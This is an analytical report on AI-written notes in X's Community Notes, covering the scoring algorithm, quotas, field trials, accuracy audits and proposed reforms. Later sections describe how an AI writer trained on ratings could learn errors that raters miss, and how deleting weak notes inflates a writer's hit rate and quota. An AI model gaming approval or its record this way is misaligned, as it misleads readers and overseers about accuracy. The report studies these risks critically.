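The experiments on mixed groups involved a few thousand people at most. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) reports that contributors to Community Notes on X gave about 34 million ratings to 424,000 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. AI note writers joined at the start of that period, so the ratings show whether people who usually disagree will accept corrections from an AI.

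### From proposal to display

Any contributor can propose a note on a post. A note is a short text, usually with a link to a source, and at first only other contributors see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. The bridging algorithm counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and turns them into a helpfulness score. A note with a high enough score appears under the post for everyone, and one with a very low score gets the status "not helpful". The rest stay in a queue called "Needs More Ratings".

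Most notes never leave that queue. Purnell counted 9.6% of the notes in those seven months as displayed and 4.0% as receiving a negative verdict. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier findings that 91% of posts with a proposed note never get a visible one, and that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred.

A high score does not always get a note displayed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed and about five to get a negative verdict. X's ranking guide, revised in March 2025, adds a wait of at least 30 minutes. A second model can extend the wait to 180 minutes if it predicts that the note would soon lose its status. A 2024 copy of the official Community Notes guide describes a second round of scoring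 that counts only contributors with at least ten ratings and a rater score of 0.66 or more. Contributors earn a higher rater score by accurately predicting what people with different views will find helpful. Purnell also describes a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

### How the algorithm discounts one-sided approval

The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*. Li and colleagues give it as

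$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i_u* is the rater's general tendency to approve of notes, and *i_n* is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the rater's factor by the note's factor. It is positive when the two have the same sign, so it raises the predicted rating when a note suits the rater's viewpoint and lowers it when the note doesn't.

The algorithm uses only the ratings and estimates the values that best reproduce them. Although it is given no information about the raters' politics, the rater factors correlate closely with political ideology. Raters on the left tend to have negative values and those on the right positive values.

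Suppose left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, right-leaning raters have a factor of +1, and none of them is especially generous or strict. The overall mean is 0.25 and the threshold for display is 0.40. Left-leaning raters strongly like Note A and right-leaning raters dislike it, while both groups moderately like Note B.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 80 people, average rating 1.0 | 50 people, average rating 0.7 |
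| Right-leaning raters | 20 people, average rating 0.0 | 50 people, average rating 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula has to match both sides' ratings:

$$0.25 + i_n - f_n = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.25 + i_n + f_n = 0$$

Adding the two equations gives *i_n* = 0.25, and subtracting them gives *f_n* = −0.5. The factor term accounts for the whole difference between the two sides, so the score *i_n* is the midpoint between their averages, 0.5, minus the overall mean. The score would therefore still be 0.25 if there were 20 or 800 enthusiasts instead of 80.

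If no right-leaning people had rated Note A, only the first equation would apply, and many pairs of values would satisfy it, such as a score of 0.75 and a factor of 0, or a score of 0 and a factor of −0.75. Li and colleagues explain that the algorithm attributes as much as it can to the factors, so its result tends towards the second pair, and the note still fails.

This differs from the two-group example at the start of the report, which required a majority in each camp. A note with an average rating of 1.0 on the left and 0.4 on the right has a midpoint of 0.7 and a score of 0.45, so it would pass this simplified version even though most raters on the right might dislike it. The filter for polarized notes might still stop it.

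### The rules for AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can connect one to X, using an account that isn't already a Community Notes contributor. X's instructions for developers allow one note per post, with at most 280 characters and a link to a source.

A new AI writer first has to pass three automatic tests on its 50 most recent notes, which Miller and colleagues describe:

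- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them.
- A model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful must score at least 30% of the notes above the bottom fifth of past displayed notes. No more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these tests checks whether the notes are true. The third measures whether a note addresses the post's claims without offering opinions, which a false note can do.

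Of the 65 accounts that began the process by mid-2026, 32 went on to publish a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active. Once admitted, a writer gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{displayed} - \text{rejected}}{\text{displayed} + \text{rejected} + \text{undecided}}$$

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
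| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the daily note quota by ten, so an operator gains far more from predicting raters' reactions than from writing more notes. The standard is also high compared with human performance. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% are displayed and 9.0% get a negative verdict, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would get the minimum of about five notes a day, or two a day if eight of its last ten verdicts were negative.

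AI writers can't choose posts freely either. They draw on feeds of posts where users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether something is true. In June 2026, the smallest feed had 428 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. A writer needs a better record to see the larger feeds, where posts arrive sooner but a smaller share of them deserves a note.

Raters see purple text on the rating form identifying a note as AI-written, so their ratings may reflect their attitude to AI as well as the note itself. AI notes otherwise go through the same scoring as human notes, and only human ratings can get them displayed.

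A rejected or unrated note can still do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that in October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note wrongly stating that a new video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. X never displayed the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since disappeared.

### A field trial on the same posts

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker had both worked on the earlier proposal to let AI write notes, which gave them a stake in the result, but they published their method and used X's public data. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

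The AI note writer used two models. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It declined to write notes on 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and on another 7% for lack of evidence.

Raters in the political center gave AI notes about 10 points more than human notes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and Bakker's main model lets this advantage vary with the rater's factor *f*:

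$$\text{AI advantage} = 0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

| Rater factor | AI advantage in points |
|---|---|
| −1 (far left) | 0 |
| −0.5 | +10 |
| 0 (center) | +10 |
| +0.5 | +1 |
| +1 (far right) | −17 |

The advantage shrinks towards both ends of the spectrum, but much faster on the right, where it becomes a disadvantage at a factor of about 0.55. The figures for the extremes are the least certain because the formula fits a smooth curve to the results. A simpler version with three groups of raters gives an advantage of about 10 points among left-leaning and neutral raters and about 1 point among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the spectrum preferred the AI notes, but the preference on the right was so small that it may not be real.

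Although AI notes got better ratings, X displayed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. Their AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they noticed a problem. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

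The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome the pull. Suppose raters consistently score a note 0.5 above what the algorithm would otherwise predict for them. With *n* ratings and a penalty of 3 (a made-up value), the best-fitting score is

$$\frac{0.5\,n}{n+3}$$

If two notes are of equal quality, one with ten ratings scores 0.38 and one with fifty scores 0.47. With a threshold of 0.40, only the note with fifty ratings would pass.

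Timing may not explain the whole difference. Nearly half of the posts (783) had an AI note and no human one. People may not have written notes on those posts because few had seen them or because the posts didn't need a correction, and either reason would make the AI note less likely to be displayed.

To remove the effect of timing, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. If 51 people rated the human note, 22 rated the AI note and 15 rated both, only the ratings from those 15 would count. Li and Bakker then ran X's scoring algorithm again on the remaining 13,721 ratings, which covered 1,674 notes on 663 posts.

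The average helpfulness score was now 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, a small but statistically significant difference. By these scores, 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes would have been displayed, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are low because the average note kept only about eight ratings. The method can't correct for the order in which people read the notes. Someone who had learned the facts from the first note may have judged the second one differently.

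The advantage of AI notes also looks modest when the same person rates an AI note and a human note on the same post. Across nearly 22,000 such comparisons, raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0%, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. Most ratings seem to depend more on whether the post needs a note than on who wrote the note.

### What raters liked and disliked

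The reasons raters gave suggest that AI notes benefited from their sources and tone. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful credited AI notes with good sources 58% of the time and human notes 51% of the time. Among less satisfied raters, 15% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes, but they called the two kinds incorrect about equally often. AI notes cited Reuters and the BBC much more than human notes did, while human notes relied more on other X posts.

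AI notes did worst on whether the post needed a note at all. Less satisfied raters marked 37% of them as "not needed", compared with 26% of human notes. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer often took jokes, satire or opinions literally. Purnell found the same weakness across all AI writers, including one that correctly identified where a meme character came from when the post was only making a joke. Raters flagged AI notes as unnecessary about 277,000 times in seven months, which Purnell estimates took 6,900 hours of volunteer time, assuming 90 seconds per rating.

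In Purnell's data, every AI note classified its post as misleading, while 18% of human notes did not. The cause may be how operators set up their AI writers. Purnell says the connection X provides gives AI writers no other choice, but X's instructions for developers list both options.

### The Community Writer

By June 2026, the largest AI writer was X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who built it, all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they run the system, operate its biggest participant and evaluate the results. Outsiders can check some of this because the notes, ratings and code are public. The Community Writer also has to meet the same admission tests and quotas as other AI writers.

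From 2 to 29 June 2026, it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. (These figures leave out collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and revises in response to ratings, as described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).) Compared with everyone else's notes, human and AI together, its notes were

$$\frac{52/41}{48/59} \approx 1.6 \text{ times as likely to reach display}$$

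and produced

$$\frac{52/22}{48/78} \approx 3.8 \text{ times as many displayed notes per rating}$$

The second number is larger because each of the AI writer's notes used only about 40% as many ratings as other notes. Most of the AI writer's efficiency therefore comes from using fewer ratings per note, and only part from writing notes that people like better.

The saving starts before anything is written. A first model estimates from a post's content, views, author and other data whether any note on it is likely to reach display. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft up to three notes each, and further models throw out most of the drafts. This is what happened to the posts in the largest feed over the four weeks:

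| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the first model | 116,649 |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 |
| Given a proposed note | 8,981 |
| Given a displayed note | 946 |

Human raters saw notes on only about one in eight of the posts for which the AI had drafted one.

Past ratings shape nearly every stage. SpaceXAI trained one of the two Grok versions on what people had previously found helpful. It trained another model to predict whether a draft will be displayed and to reject the weak ones. A third model compares each draft with the writer's 100 most recent displayed notes and 100 recent failures. This resembles the training on community feedback that Li and colleagues proposed. Their worry about "helpfulness hacking" applies here as well, because a mistake that raters regularly overlook would also pass these filters. One filter does check the evidence directly, by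 comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a photograph is old, for example, the source has to contain the same photograph.

After a note goes out for rating, another model checks its ratings every 60 seconds and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to succeed. The model usually needs at least five ratings to do this, but three are enough if it is very confident. It uses the number of ratings from the left, center and right, and the faults people ticked. The published design does not require both sides to have rated the note before the model deletes it. A note that a few early raters dislike can therefore be deleted before people who might have supported it have seen it.

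Deleting notes saves volunteers' time, but it also improves the writer's record. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 15 are displayed and 10 get a negative verdict. The hit rate is then 5%, which allows 15 notes a day. If the writer deletes those 10 before the verdict, they still count as submissions but not as rejections, so the hit rate is 15% and the quota rises to 200. Because deletion also lowers the rejection rate, a low rate is weak evidence of the quality of such a writer's notes. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes as low quality in their own comparisons.

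The Community Writer has also largely overcome the delay that held back Li and Bakker's notes. A tenth of the posts in the largest feed arrive within nine minutes of publication. When both it and another writer proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it deleted.

### Whether AI notes add to human ones

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no proposed note from a human and 30% had none from an AI. They take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. But the figure can't show how many of those posts would have got a human note if the AI hadn't written one first.

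Displayed notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them at the end, everyone else had about 89 notes displayed (186 × 0.48) for every 100 at the start, so human-written displayed notes fell by at least a tenth. People may have written fewer notes, or AI notes may have drawn raters away from theirs.

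Purnell found that human volunteers proposed 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026, with no downward trend. The loss of interest that Li and colleagues feared had not happened by then, but Purnell's data end before AI notes became the majority of those displayed.

### Why the counts differ

Published figures for the share of displayed notes written by AI range from 5% to more than 50%. CJR made the earliest count, in autumn 2025. Purnell, writing for the think tank R Street Institute, covered the first seven months. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted notes in May 2026, and Miller and colleagues' figures are for June.

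| Period | Whose notes | Share of proposed notes | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | – | 5–10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | – | 50.3% |
| 2 to 29 June 2026 | Community Writer only | 41% | 52% |

Most of the difference is real growth. Purnell's average includes both September 2025, when AI wrote 93 notes, and February 2026, when it wrote 8,109. If human notes were displayed at the same rate in February as over the whole period, AI wrote about a fifth of the displayed notes that month. In that case, the share must have more than doubled by May. Purnell expected AI to write 10% to 20% of all proposed notes by the middle of 2026, and the Community Writer alone wrote twice the upper percentage.

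The counts also use different units. Purnell and Indicator counted accounts, while Miller and colleagues counted everything from one operator, which uses several accounts. Indicator described its eight accounts as anonymous and wrote that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Some of those accounts may have belonged to the Community Writer, since its share was so large a few weeks later.

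Studies disagree on whether AI notes do better than human notes. Purnell found that 18.0% of AI notes reached display, compared with 8.9% of human notes, while Li and Bakker found human notes ahead. The choice of posts can explain this. Purnell compared AI notes, which are written on posts that users have flagged, with human notes on any post, including ones that hardly anyone saw. Li and Bakker compared notes within one set of flagged posts, where the human rate was 18.0%, about double the human rate in Purnell's study. Much of the AI advantage in Purnell's study probably comes from writing on posts where any decent note has a good chance of being displayed.

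Purnell's human group also includes some automated notes, because Purnell identified AI writers by their registration with X's official connection. CJR found an automated account without that registration that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, all warning about deceptive websites. Purnell's method would have counted those notes as human.

Purnell prefers another measure, the share of notes with a favorable verdict among those that got any verdict. That share was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. It leaves out the 71.5% of AI notes that still needed more ratings. Purnell estimates that 7,040 of those lacked only raters, and that 6,193 of the 7,040 would have been displayed if enough people had rated them. The estimate assumes they were as good as the notes that did get a verdict. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful,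 so many of the notes with too few ratings may have been skipped for that reason.

The number of notes that get displayed will probably remain limited by how many notes raters have time to review. In June 2026, 54% of the notes in the queue had fewer than ten ratings, which left them practically no chance of being displayed, whatever their quality. More AI writers can add notes faster, but only volunteers can rate them, and a growing share of the notes those volunteers see comes from one operator's models.

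## Whether agreement across viewpoints shows that a note is true

X displays a note only after enough people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. The note may still be inaccurate, because raters don't have to check its source before they vote. Approving a note is also different from correcting it, which involves finding an error in a draft and fixing it in a later version.

A note might give the wrong date for a photograph of a flood, such as 2019 instead of 2021. Raters on both sides may still approve it because it is calm and links to a news site. If a rater points out the error and the writer corrects the date, the new version may never get enough ratings to appear.

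A wrong note could do real damage. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts of a post fall by 46% after a note appears on it. Reposts presumably also fall when the post is right and the note is wrong.

### Audits of notes written by people

The best-known audit concerns COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues, who published it in JAMA in 2024, identified 657 notes on the subject from December 2022 to December 2023, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. They checked a random sample of 205, and the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, as CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports. They judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate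 and 0.5% inaccurate, which works out to 200, four and one. (Later papers give the main figure as 97% or 98%, depending on how they round it.)

One of the 205 notes was wrong, so the true error rate could be nearly 3%, which is still low. 93% of the notes cited highly or moderately credible sources. However, all of these notes predate AI note writers, and one of the researchers said they typically addressed "obvious misinformation", which is fairly easy to correct. UC San Diego also reports no comparison with notes that raters rejected, so the result can't show whether the vote picked out the accurate notes or nearly all of them were accurate to begin with.

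*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared 634 health notes that raters had found helpful with 634 that raters had found unhelpful, all written before August 2025. GPT-4.1 judged whether each note's source was relevant and, if so, whether the note represented it faithfully.

| | Rated helpful | Rated not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant source | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevant source, faithfully represented | 75.2% | 44.3% |

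The raters' vote helps predict whether a note passes both tests, since 477 of the approved notes did, compared with 281 of the rejected ones. But a quarter of the approved notes failed at least one test, and the vote's AUROC for predicting which notes pass is only about 0.66 in this sample.

The two audits can both be right, because a note can be true and badly sourced. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of an irreversible heart condition in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note whose source was a general page on heart disease that didn't mention the vaccines. The note was presumably right to dispute the claim, but the page gave no evidence against it. The audits also used different judges, doctors in one and GPT-4.1 in the other, and GPT-4.1 may have been stricter or wrong more often.

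Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, but their evidence is indirect. Two experts reviewed 89 approved notes that misrepresented their sources and found unsupported claims, distorted details and overgeneralizations. These errors don't show why raters liked the notes.

### Displayed notes on posts that may be true

A note can also wrongly appear on an accurate post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true. That 1.6% was 152 posts, with 171 displayed notes between them. Of those notes, 98 stated that the post's central claim was false, so in each of those cases either Grok or the note was presumably wrong.

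The study can't settle which. When a second AI model, from Perplexity, checked a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts, it disagreed with about 16% of those it could resolve. At that rate, roughly 1,500 of the 9,785 posts that Grok judged true would be doubtful, more than enough to account for all the conflicts. Most of the other displayed notes on these posts objected to the central claim's framing, a missing detail or outdated information rather than disputing the claim itself.

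The same data give weak evidence that requiring agreement works better than counting ratings. Notes that called a post misleading got a slightly larger share of "helpful" ratings when Grok judged the post false (54.7%) than when it judged the post true (47.8%). But among posts with at least one such note, X displayed one on 27.5% of those judged false and 15.5% of those judged true. The notes on posts judged true had more ratings (a median of 79, compared with 45), so a shortage of ratings doesn't explain why X displayed them less often.

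This depends on Grok's verdicts being right more often than not. The study also doesn't separate AI notes from human ones. In an earlier comparison that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with professional fact checkers 57.9% of the time. The fact checkers are an imperfect standard too, since they agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time.

### The missing audit of AI-written notes

There seems to be no independent audit of whether the AI notes that X displays are accurate. Li and Bakker measured how the notes were rated and whether X displayed them. Miller and colleagues measured both, as well as speed and views.

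CJR found many AI notes that were wrong or missed crucial context. One, written in autumn 2025, referred to President Trump as a "private citizen". Another placed a September 2025 incident after the end of his presidency. Raters kept both from appearing. The AI writer that wrote the false note about the Boston protest later corrected it.

These cases are mildly reassuring about mistakes that any rater can spot. They can't show how many errors raters missed, because counting those would require checking the notes that passed review.

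An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to testing accuracy. In it, AI models researched and wrote their own notes on the same 1,268 health posts. Notes by OpenAI's o3 had a relevant source and represented it faithfully 94% of the time on posts where raters had approved the human note, and 90% of the time where they had rejected it. The figures for the human notes were 75% and 44%. Small models did much worse than o3, with Llama 3.1 8B at about 60% on both sets of posts.

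So a strong model can probably write better-sourced notes than the average volunteer. But the judge, GPT-4.1, came from the same company as o3, and AI judges tend to favor models similar to themselves. X users also never voted on the notes, so the experiment can't show which errors would have survived a vote.

In a proper audit, experts would check displayed and rejected notes by both AI and human writers, without knowing which was which. The audit would have to be larger than the COVID-19 audit. It would need about 900 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2.5% from one of 5%.

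### Drafts that raters help to revise

Collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026, come closest to testing whether review corrects errors, because raters can say what is wrong with a draft and see whether the next version fixes it. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, Grok researches it and drafts a note. Raters vote on the draft as usual and can also suggest changes in their own words. Grok may then revise the draft, and is most likely to do so after a "not helpful" rating.

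*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 versions of these notes written up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts, and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticized a source, but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment.

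On average, the last version of a note had a higher helpfulness score than the first, and notes with more revisions gained more. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because Grok mostly replaces drafts that got bad ratings. Some bad ratings are chance, so the next version would tend to score higher even if it were no better. Consistent with this, the paper found that versions with lower scores gained more at the next revision.

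A more detailed analysis adjusts for the starting score. It covers 285 revisions in which Grok adopted at least one suggestion:

| Feature of the adopted suggestions | Associated change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|
| Challenged the main claim | +0.085 |
| Concerned whether the post needed a note, or other policy | +0.086 |
| Edited the wording or format | +0.081 |
| Came from a rater who rates a lot | +0.037 |
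| Came from an ideologically extreme rater | −0.034 |

The gain of 0.085 associated with feedback on the main claim is about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note needs for display. Such feedback is where factual errors would be expected to come up, so the gain is an encouraging sign that raters can correct an AI. But edits to wording were associated with almost the same gain, and suggestions with links or other verifiable evidence did no better than the rest. These estimates are rough because they come from only 285 revisions, but they are consistent with approval depending about as much on presentation as on substance.

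No one checked whether the revised notes were more accurate. A revision that replaced a true but unwelcome sentence with a vaguer one could also have raised the score.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. If the 1.8% counts each version of a note separately, the share of posts that got a displayed note could be as high as 3.3%, still far below the other two rates.

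The main reason seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed, so at least half of the collaborative notes had almost no chance of being displayed. Each new version also starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version rated the second. The paper suggests carrying earlier ratings forward, using the people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion changed.

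The raters who did take part had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and their political leanings were more polarized.

The low display rate doesn't prove that these notes are bad. More than three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so those posts may have been harder or less visible.

### What a rising approval rate can hide

An AI writer trained to win ratings might learn to be right more often, or it might learn to make mistakes that raters don't notice. Suppose it produces 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are accurate, 60 contain an obvious error and 40 contain a hidden one. Raters approve 30% of the accurate notes, 5% of those with obvious errors and 30% of those with hidden errors, which look the same to them as accurate notes. Training then gets rid of the obvious errors:

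| | Displayed notes | Wrong notes among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 285 | 15 | 5.3% |
| Obvious errors become accurate notes | 300 | 12 | 4.0% |
| Obvious errors become hidden errors | 300 | 30 | 10.0% |

The approval rate rises from 28.5% to 30% either way. Someone who looked only at the ratings couldn't tell whether the writer had become more accurate or more misleading.

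The Community Writer, which SpaceXAI runs, is open to this objection because past approval shapes both its training and its filters. The worry has some support from research on chatbots, where models trained to predict people's preferences often favor confident answers whether or not they are correct. It is not known whether this has happened on Community Notes.

Defenders of the system reasonably reply that anyone can open a note's source, and that at least one side usually has a motive to look for mistakes in the note. Outsiders can also search the public notes and ratings for a pattern of errors.

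These safeguards depend on somebody using them, though. If Wu and colleagues are right, raters approved many notes whose links didn't support them.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that by October 2026, X ran the six AI writers that dominated Community Notes. If those six use similar models and filters, they could make the same kind of hidden error in many notes at once.

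### Late notes and missing notes

Agreement also takes time. Wu and colleagues found that on health posts, the first note came a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict a median of 7.2 hours after the note. In Li and Bakker's field trial, the notes that were displayed took a median of 7.4 hours to appear if AI wrote them and 5.9 hours if people did, a difference that could be due to chance.

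Users who ask Grok about a post typically get an answer in about a minute. For posts in Wack and Warren's study that eventually displayed a note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok. Only 5.7% of these posts displayed a note before the first question to Grok.

Most posts never get a Community Note. Of the 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about, 84.4% had no proposed note and 3.3% had a displayed one. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

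People with different viewpoints may never agree on the most divisive claims. DiResta, who built an AI note writer for those elections and has supported Community Notes since 2022, writes that "consensus has its limits" and that the belief in rigged elections has become an article of faith in the MAGA movement. A correct note on such a claim needs approval from people who would have to go against their own side to give it.

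The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is true. It is even weaker because X's rules don't allow notes that confirm a post to be displayed. Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied. A larger share of their ratings were "helpful" than for notes that called a post misleading (60.6% vs. 50.0%), but the confirming notes got slightly better ratings on posts that Grok judged false than on those it judged true. Displaying confirming notes would help people who doubt a true post, but the raw share of "helpful" ratings would be a poor way to choose which ones to display.

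### Publishing by precedent

Some notes wait only because they have too few ratings to overcome the algorithm's pull towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* puts the penalty behind that pull, for which the earlier example used a made-up value of 3, at about 9. If *k* people rate a note, and their ratings are on average *r* above what the algorithm would otherwise predict, the note reaches display only if

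$$r \ge 0.40\left(1+\frac{9}{k}\right)$$

*r* has to be at least 0.76 with ten ratings, 0.47 with 50, and 0.44 with 100.

A mildly favorable rating can move a note further from being displayed. Each new rating raises the total support the note needs by 0.40, so a rating only 0.30 above the prediction adds less support than that increase.

About a third of the queued notes that met X's other main conditions had good enough ratings on average but too few ratings. Waiting often doesn't help, since 44% of the older notes in this group got no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

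The paper, from November 2026, proposes to judge a note by precedent. A new note would appear if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes that X had displayed before. The comparison uses four measures for each side of the political divide, and the new note has to match or beat the old one on all eight:

- the weight of support
- the weight of opposition, where less is better
- the number of ratings
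- the number of ratings from people far from the center

As further safeguards, the note needs a minimum amount of support, equivalent to about eight typical ratings, and must not be rated lower on every measure than a note that raters rejected. It must still pass if one strongly opposed rating is added on either side.

The rule would have published 105,019 of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, while X published 91,670. Using the rule alongside X's system would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. For notes that both would publish, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, which is small compared with the delays above.

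X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, whose ratings are a less partisan measure of quality. These users rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, close to the 86.5% for notes that only X's system published but below the 90.8% for all of X's published notes. About a third of the added notes would no longer have passed once all their ratings had been collected. The paper suggests rechecking added notes until their status becomes final.

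All of this still measures approval. The precedents are based on how people rated earlier notes, not on what those notes said, so a false note approved despite weak support would make it easier for other weakly supported notes to appear.

The rule also makes it harder to suppress corrections but easier to publish false ones. Under the current system, one established account can block 24.4% of the notes it targets, and five accounts together can get 4.0% published. With the rule added, one account can block 5.6%, and five can get 17.7% published.

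Other research cited in the paper suggests that the current system is already vulnerable. In simulations, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Accounts that don't really disagree can also build up records that make them look like opponents, then vote together so that a note appears to have agreement across viewpoints.

### An expert tier

The 29 fact checkers interviewed by Bozkurt and colleagues would send the hardest cases to professionals. One called community notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Interviewees complained that nobody knows who writes and rates the notes or what standards they follow. They also worried about what one called a "loud minority" of users, and about AI that misreads local politics and language. One fact checker working in Southeast Asia rarely saw a note on X.

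They did see uses for the system. Some of them follow community notes to learn which claims are spreading, and the notes sometimes supply background or early leads for their own investigations.

Bozkurt and colleagues turn these views into a tiered design. Users flag posts, and AI classifies and routes them. Contributors write quick notes on simpler claims, with AI helping them draft. Fact checkers investigate complex or high-stakes claims, and contributors can pass claims up to them.

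The case for this tier is strongest for errors that raters on both sides lack the knowledge to find. The tier would also allow a correct note to appear on a claim that one party refuses to give up, though that party might not believe the note. The evidence so far consists of interviews, and nobody has tested whether such a system would publish fewer wrong notes.

Experts would also be slow. During the 2022 US midterms, the median professional fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared, according to research cited in *Needs More Ratings*. A platform could show a community note in the meantime and replace it if the experts disagreed.

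Much would depend on the first step, in which AI decides which claims are high-stakes. If the AI classed a dangerous claim as minor, experts would see it only if a volunteer passed it on.
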